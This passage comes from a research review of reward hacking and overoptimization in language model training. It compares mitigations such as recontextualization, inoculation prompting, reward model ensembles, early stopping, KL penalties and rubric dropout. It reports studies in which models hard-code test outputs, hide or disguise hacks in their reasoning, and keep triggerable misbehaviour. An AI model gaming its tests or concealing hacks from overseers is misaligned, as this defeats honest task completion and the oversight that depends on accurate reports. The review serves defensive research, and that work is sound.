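The probability $p$ cancels out, so in this model the training prompt makes no difference. Only the answering prompt helps, by making lies rarer. If 5% of answers are lies instead of 20%, the push falls by about 70%. A real network may learn differently depending on the prompt, but the calculation is a reason not to assume that results from fine-tuning on selected answers also hold for reinforcement learning.

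### What recontextualization costs

Recontextualization can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already sound. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0%. Recontextualization also led to a lower true reward, 1.71 compared with 1.90. One commenter on the post concluded that developers should not use the method when they are unsure whether training will teach the bad behaviour.

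Another commenter suggested changing the prompt only for answers that a monitor flags. This would leave most of the data unchanged, but Azarbal and colleagues point out that a behaviour the reward fails to penalise may also be hard for a monitor to detect. The subtler hacks would then still earn reward under ordinary prompts.

The method can also weaken instruction following. In the deception experiment, every training prompt told the policy to lie, but only about a quarter of its early answers were deceptive, so it could learn to ignore instructions. In the flattery experiment, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 60.1 before training, 57.6 after ordinary training and about 55.5 after recontextualization. General knowledge, which the researchers tested only in GPT-4.1-mini, did not consistently decline.

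Training on answers generated under a different prompt could also slow learning in algorithms designed for on-policy data. If a long run makes the policy behave the same way under both prompts, the contrast between them disappears. Azarbal and colleagues have not observed this, but their runs were short.

One reader proposed changing the environment instead of the instruction. Developers would have the policy solve tasks in a secure environment, then train it as if it had produced the same solutions in an environment with a loophole. This might teach the policy to ignore opportunities to hack, which is closer to what developers want than resistance to bad instructions. However, the method requires environments that behave alike apart from the loophole, and a policy that seems not to notice obvious opportunities to hack might generalise in unexpected ways.

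### Learning to hack from answers without hacks

Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can teach hacking even when the data contain no hacks. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Azarbal and Gillioz again used coding problems with a wrong test. A system prompt told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant treating particular inputs as special cases, and 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked the data by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers without the system prompt.

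On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the original system prompt hacked significantly more often than it had before training. Training on the same answers with that prompt reduced hacking. The model trained without the prompt hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks. This comparison makes the effect look stronger, because the model trained on hacks had trained with the prompt that encouraged hacking, and such prompts tend to limit how far a behaviour spreads to ordinary requests.

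Since no final answer was a hack, $q$ was zero, and the simple calculation predicts a fall in hacking. But that calculation leaves out the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one case, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests before writing the correct function. Azarbal and Gillioz conclude that training reinforced this way of thinking along with the honest answer. Training on the final code alone would test this explanation directly, and they agreed with commenters that this would be valuable.

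Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had hacked often before training. One commenter had suggested that a model which already considers hacking most of the time learns little from more reasoning about it, so the honest endings matter more. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the downward push at $q = 0$ is largest when $p$ is high. In all these models, training without the system prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

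Commenters also questioned how perfect the test was, because filtering out hacks makes the training answers differ from those in the test and might favour problems on which hacking is unnatural. Azarbal replied that drawing ten answers per problem had kept many of the problems that invited hacking. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today, but it is still a practical concern for developers who collect solutions under a prompt that stresses passing the tests, then delete the prompt before fine-tuning.

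### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also trains the policy under a permissive prompt that developers remove before deployment. But the training answers may be generated under that same prompt or taken from a fixed dataset.

In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, under a prompt that told it to speak Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English but wrote in capitals. Wichers and colleagues, in research published by Anthropic, applied the same method to examples of test-case hacking, adding an instruction to hack to every training prompt. The resulting models hacked less when that instruction was absent.

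A larger test combines the method with clean examples. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026), Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models on Python solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs. The table shows how often the models hard-coded answers to new problems. The last two columns are averages over the inoculation prompt and close variants of it.

| Model | No inoculation, ordinary prompts | Inoculated, ordinary prompts | Inoculated, hacking requested | Starting model, hacking requested |
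|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The reduction under ordinary prompts is large and consistent, though some of it may come from the clean examples.

Reinforcement learning has given less consistent results. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence explaining how to override the test to the training prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence. However, Qwen2.5-7B's true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, so cleaning the supervised data or penalising hacks preserved more of the model's skill.

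Wong, Engels and Nanda found only partial protection in their own coding tasks. In some runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up hacking little under ordinary prompts, while in others it learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. Their results may differ from Khalifa and colleagues' because the latter's Qwen2.5-7B had already seen hacks in its supervised data. Wong and colleagues' model hacked in fewer than 0.1% of its answers before training, so it may have had to learn to hack during the run, even with permission.

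Whether the method works also depends on the behaviour it targets. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors. In this task the model must give the correct answer, not just agree less often, and inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction.

### Less hacking or less harm from hacking

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic inoculated models by training them in coding environments with a system prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. According to Jose and Stastny, these models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned, and inoculation prevented the broader misalignment more reliably than the other remedies tested.

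Jose and Stastny replicated this with Llama 3.3 70B, using a prompt that described passing the tests as the only goal and hacking as aligned behaviour. Over five runs, the inoculated models had very similar misalignment scores to models that had never learned to hack. In another outside replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the result may depend on the model or the setup.

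In reply to a question about the deception experiment, Azarbal suggested why permission can fail to reduce hacking in reinforcement learning. A prompt that asks for lies makes the policy produce more of them, which gives training more lies to reinforce. This partly cancels the benefit of attributing those lies to the prompt. Fixed datasets avoid the problem because the prompt cannot change answers that already exist.

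Part of the benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt rather than from the permission that prompt gives. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that almost any fixed training prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt. When the prompt is removed, the model shows less of the behaviour it learned, including behaviour the developers wanted. This is another form of the conditional policies that Barzdukas and colleagues studied.

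The meaning of the prompt still seems to contribute to the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters and compared prompts that asked for the bad trait with placebo prompts. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than the placebos did.

### When the training prompt comes back

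Even successful inoculation may leave the behaviour in the model. In Africa and Holmes's table, two of the three inoculated models hard-coded far more often than the starting model when prompted to. Gemma already complied almost every time before training, so its result is little evidence of what inoculation left behind.

A prompt can bring back misbehaviour even if it contains no instruction to misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These models showed almost no misalignment on standard questions, but became misaligned when the researchers gave the questions a similar educational framing. Models trained on secure code did not. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could therefore miss the problem, and users might trigger it by accident with requests that resemble the training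 prompt.

Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger impossible to type. They replaced the English instruction with a new token that they had trained to represent the bad behaviour, then removed the token from the finished model. When users asked for hard-coding in English, Qwen hard-coded 29.7% of the time and OLMo 10.4%, both less than the starting models, but Gemma still did so 73.7% of the time. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. When the training data were reckless sports advice, an attacker with access to the weights could recover some of the harmful behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

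Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup defence for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Which way the prompts should differ

To reduce reward hacking, developers should train the model with a prompt that invites hacking more than the prompt used to generate the answers did. They can make the training prompt more permissive or the answering prompt stricter. If the answers come from a fixed dataset, they can change only the training prompt.

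Prohibiting hacking in both the answering and training prompts is less effective. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested five instructions on four models, some requesting hacks and others prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, prohibitions kept hacking below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest removing a prohibition before computing the update, so that the policy learns to behave well without it.

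How specific the permission should be probably depends on where the answers come from. Mallen observes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised training worked best with instructions close to the exact misbehaviour, such as writing code that passes only the given test. Mallen expects recontextualization to need specific prompts too, because its answers, like those in supervised training, come from a different prompt. In the School of Reward Hacks experiment, however, the general instruction did better. A developer who doesn't know which hack the policy will find would have to rely on general wording.

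## Ensembles, early stopping and KL penalties compared with changing the data

Developers who change the training data usually also use an older defence, such as an ensemble, early stopping or a KL penalty. These older methods have a longer record of controlled experiments, many of which follow a 2022 set-up that made overoptimization easy to measure.

### The curves of rise and decline

Collecting human votes at every stage of many training runs would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimized against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling,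 the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one the proxy scores highest.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. The gain in true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then fit the results of a test with 60,000.

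Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced overoptimization, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but did not overoptimize more.

The KL penalty did not help much. At any given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged. It affected the true reward only by making training settle closer to the starting model, and a developer could get the same result by stopping a run without a penalty at that distance. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao said that this result had also appeared in other environments but was sensitive to the training settings. Where the result holds, early stopping takes less compute, because one run passes through many distances, while finding the best penalty takes several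 runs.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled training as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, given $M$ comparisons between answers. If each answer has probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt, a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most

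$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Increasing the KL divergence much beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence. If $M$ grows from 10,000 to 100,000 and $p$ is 1, the largest possible gain rises by about 11%. A curve of this form fit the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge very well, though they used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of answers, not reinforcement learning.

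Adding more data of the same kind therefore helps slowly, which is one reason to look for comparisons that give the reward model new information. The bound assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing the rewards, so it does not cover adversarial examples aimed at a reward model's known mistakes.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In some runs they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree on about that share.

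In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles achieved a final true reward about 30% higher than a single reward model did when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average, but using either of the two more cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (strength 0.01) to them stopped it without noticeably lowering true reward. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger to stop it, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. This is some of the clearest evidence that combining two defences can work better than using one alone.

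Results on human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. They compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the policy's summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

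Even the more varied ensembles missed some hacks. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a model to write higher-quality summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries short and removed numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ usefully on borderline answers but can all be wrong in the same way on answers far from their training data.

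The coding example shows how much depends on sharing. Suppose each of five reward models gives the exploit either its true reward of −3 or a mistaken 5, and all of them score the other answers correctly. With a KL penalty strength of 0.5, the optimal policy would use the exploit this often:

| Reward models that overrate the exploit | Mean score | Use of exploit, mean score | Use of exploit, lowest score |
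|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.8 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.4 | 4% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 51% | 51% |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the result of training on the ensemble approaches that of training on the true reward as more models are added. Adding models does not remove an error that they all share.

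Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this compute by using a single network with three output layers that each give a score. This network did about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass over the data instead of three. But the three outputs share nearly the whole network, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest they would also share many errors.

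### Hiding part of the scoring list

When the proxy is a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria, developers can get some of the variety of an ensemble from a single judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls because the judge already marks every criterion in one call.

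Hiding criteria gives training a noisier signal from answers that rely on one criterion, but it does not make an exploit less rewarding on average. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition about why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

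They trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the true reward on separate benchmarks. In the main medical run without dropout, the true reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%. The table compares each ordinary run's peak with the average true reward between steps 400 and 600.

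| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% hidden | Late average, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

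Dropout improved the late average in 11 of 12 cases and left it unchanged in the other, but it did not prevent the decline. In the 8B science runs, the true reward fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Every late average with dropout is below the peak of the run without it, so a developer who could stop at the right time would gain more from stopping than from dropout. Picking the best checkpoint on the test data slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, but the differences on the science questions are too large for that to matter much.

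The two methods could be used together. The 8B model's best checkpoints scored slightly higher with half the criteria hidden, at 31.5 against 31.2 on the medical questions and 69.8 against 67.5 on the science questions. These scores come from single runs. Dropout is most useful when there are too few trusted scores to identify the best checkpoint.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each is independently hidden 50% of the time, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together improved the true reward further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than ordinary training (27.0 against 28.2 in the 8B medical runs), perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Hiding 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than hiding none.

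### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping needs a measure that the policy isn't exploiting. The measure can be small, as in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, but it may share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less hacking with a large reward model trained on the same preference data than with a separate language model that had never seen those data.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that does not require observing the true reward, for an agent that moves between a finite number of states. The paper describes a policy by a vector $\eta$ that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is the dot product of $\eta$ and a vector of rewards, so the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors measures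 how much the two rewards differ.

Training first moves straight towards higher proxy reward. Eventually it reaches a limit, such as never taking some action, and has to turn and move along the boundary of what is possible. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the current step and the proxy's direction, and suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. In the worst case the true reward is on the far side, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the step, and the step lowers it once that sum exceeds 90°. This happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, which gives the rule to stop as soon as

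$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|R_1\|.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, which is at most $\|R_1\|$. With $\theta = 30°$, training stops when this gain falls to half that maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but agents using the rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops training once any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than assumed. For a language model, both the angle and $\eta$ would be very hard to estimate, so the rule is mainly useful for explaining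 when stopping is safe.

The problem is more practical in best-of-n sampling, where developers only have to choose $n$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as $n$ increases, the average true reward has at most one turning point. If it rises and later falls, a single value of $n$ is best.

To see why, rank a model's answers by proxy reward and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The highest of $n$ samples has position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. Now suppose that the true reward equals $u$ up to 0.95 and is zero above that, because the top 5% of answers are exploits. The average true reward is then

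$$\int_0^{0.95} u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

This value is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 for $n = 4$, then falls to 0.39 for $n = 16$ and 0.04 for $n = 64$. A proxy that is right about 95% of answers becomes harmful after fairly few samples.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the peak. The true scores can come from a stronger judge, and developers need them only once. The algorithm can also tune a softer rule, which picks among the $n$ answers at random but favours high scores. When the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, tuning this rule improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. When the proxy was always misleading, the best setting ignored the proxy scores.

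The calibration can miss rare exploits, because a set of 100 scored answers would contain about five from the top 5% but probably none from the top 0.1%. Best-of-n sampling also leaves the policy unchanged, so the model must generate $n$ answers to every request.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty needs no trusted measure while training runs, but its strength does have to suit the proxy's errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for predicting the result in advance. If $r$ is the proxy, $r^*$ the true reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy changes the true reward by

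$$\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right),$$

which is a covariance over the reference model's own answers. Developers can therefore score a sample of those answers and estimate the effect of any penalty before training.

As with best-of-n, the estimate can only account for the exploit if the sample contains it. In the coding example, the reference model uses the exploit once in 1,000 answers, so a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing none. The formula would then give an average true reward of about 1.76 at $\beta = 0.5$, while the optimal policy actually gets −0.65. The formula works best for common errors, which are also the easiest to notice.

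A KL penalty of any strength can fail when the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

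For example, suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the policy instead produces the even rarer errors above 100,000 points once in 10,000 answers, it still gains at least 10 points, and the KL divergence falls to 0.001. At least 99.99% of its answers are unchanged, so the true reward barely changes. If the probability were $e^{-x}$, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the penalty would work.

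By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. The coding example shows why independence matters. Its scores never exceed 5, yet weakening the penalty is disastrous because the worst answer has the largest error.

The researchers checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, but the scores mostly seemed light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would greatly overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. Both models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer proxies. Pass/fail tests cannot have heavy-tailed errors because their rewards are bounded.

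An ordinary KL penalty also discourages improvements that the proxy scores correctly. *GARDO* addresses this by applying the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose rewards are most uncertain. If developers measured uncertainty by disagreement between reward models, a sample that all the models scored wrongly in the same way would count as certain and escape the penalty.

### Distance in the situations a policy reaches

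A policy that takes many steps can stay close to its reference model at each one and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that controls insulin for diabetes patients and is trained on a proxy that rewards saving money. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin each time, so each decision looks ordinary, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

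Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the distance between policies by how often each one visits each state, or takes each action in each state. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behaviour more heavily. In the coding example, a policy that uses the exploit half the time has a KL divergence of about 3. The researchers penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 16 for this policy.

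Their guarantee starts from how well the proxy works before training. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the behaviour of the reference model. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the trained policy's gains over that model, each in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

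With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward is certain to improve if the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 times the square root of the divergence. Training on the right-hand side means preparing for the least favourable true reward with that correlation.

The researchers compared several penalties in four simulated settings. The table shows the true reward for each penalty at its best strength (higher is better).

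| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

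The usual penalty prevented disaster in all four settings but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings. A new penalty based on the states and actions that the policy reached did better in all four. These results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best strength for each penalty requires the true reward. The new penalty also requires developers to keep training a second network alongside the policy to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

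For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test with a language model, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The method should matter more for agents that work through long tasks, but these experiments did not include such agents.

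### Building the caution into the reward

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself cautious instead of penalizing the policy's distance from a reference policy. After ordinary reward model training, the method repeatedly samples several answers to a prompt and picks the one the reward model scores highest. It then lowers that answer's score relative to an answer from a reference policy, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting the annotators' choices, so an answer can keep a high score only if the preference data support it.

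On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, the policy's summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the training data but generally matched or beat policies trained with DPO or with Liu, Lu and colleagues' combination of DPO and a supervised loss.

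That second comparison directly tests a change in the reward model against outside examples, though only on short summaries. It also suggests that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. This method's guarantee, like Liu, Lu and colleagues', covers only policies whose answers the preference data represent well. The method wouldn't remove a mistake that annotators made consistently, because the reward model still has to predict their choices.

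Karwowski and colleagues propose a similar worst-case approach for small environments. The agent maximizes the lowest true reward possible within the assumed angle of the proxy, instead of stopping early. This finds the best cautious policy overall, not just the best one along a single training run, but it needs the same bound on the angle.

### The defences side by side

| Defence | What it needs | What it costs | Hacks it misses | Direct test against another defence |
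|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model ensemble | Several reward models, ideally with separate pretraining | Training and running each one | Those that all the models overrate | Yes: with a small KL penalty, better than a KL penalty alone (Coste and colleagues) |
| Rubric Dropout | A scoring list with varied criteria | Very little | Those that satisfy most criteria at once | No: compared with ordinary training and reweighted criteria |
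| Early stopping | Trusted scores during training | Any gains from longer training | Those that the trusted measure also rewards | Yes: about equal to a KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) |
| Stopping by angle | A bound on the proxy's error | 10% to 44% of the reward in small environments | Potentially any, if the bound is wrong | No |
| Tuned best-of-n | Trusted scores for a sample of answers | Several answers to every request | Those too rare to appear in the sample | No: compared with untuned best-of-n |
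| KL penalty | A reference model | Some useful learning | Those common in the reference model, and heavy-tailed errors | Yes: several, listed in other rows |
| Distance by states visited | A reference policy that behaves well | Training a second network | Those common in the reference policy | Yes: better than a KL penalty in four simulations (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| Pessimistic reward model | Preference data that cover good answers | An extra stage of training | Those that annotators also preferred | Yes: equal to or better than DPO with a supervised loss (Xu and colleagues) |
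| Wrong-prompt pairs | Existing preference data | 3.4 times as many pairs, and sometimes worse safety | Errors in answers that are on topic | Yes: less stable than adversarial examples (Bukharin and colleagues) |
| Adversarial examples | A policy trained to attack the reward model | Three times the computing time | Faults that all the reward models share | Yes: more stable than wrong-prompt pairs and ensembles (Bukharin and colleagues) |
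| Selected prompts | A sign of where the proxy is reliable | Scoring prompts first, and narrower practice | Those that work on the remaining prompts | Yes: trained usefully for longer than early stopping (Shafayat and colleagues) |
| Outside examples | Good answers close to the target | Collecting the examples | Those whose reward outweighs the examples | Yes: voters preferred it to a KL penalty for video (Ye and colleagues) |
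| Filtered supervised data | A way to recognize hacks | Checking every example | Those that the policy finds later | Yes: higher true reward than inoculation (Khalifa and colleagues) |
| Interleaved general data | Harmless prompts with good answers | About 5% more data | The behaviour that training directly rewards | Yes, against a KL penalty, but for emergent misalignment (Kaczér and colleagues) |
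| Recontextualization | Two contrasting prompts | Some instruction following | Those that persist under the stricter prompt | No: compared with other choices of prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that permits the hack | Sometimes lower skill | Those that similar prompts bring back | Yes: lower true reward than filtering (Khalifa and colleagues) |

Only the cells marked "yes" are based on experiments that compared two defences on the same task. The cells about needs, costs and missed hacks draw on different models and tasks, and some are inferences from how a method works. These cells can help a developer rule out a method but not rank the rest. Most of the direct comparisons come from one research team, which in several cases was testing its own method.

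Early stopping can be combined with almost every method in the table because it changes neither the reward nor the data, but the trusted measure used to decide when to stop must not be used in training. Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty also works well with an ensemble. Adding one to a pessimistic reward model may be too restrictive, since Xu and colleagues argue that a second source of caution rules out good policies for no benefit.

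Combining ensembles with wrong-prompt pairs looks promising, because the pairs target biases that reward models trained on the same data are likely to share, such as scoring lists too highly. Bukharin and colleagues tested the two methods against each other. A useful next experiment would be to train every ensemble member on the added pairs and check whether the policy still drifts towards lists.
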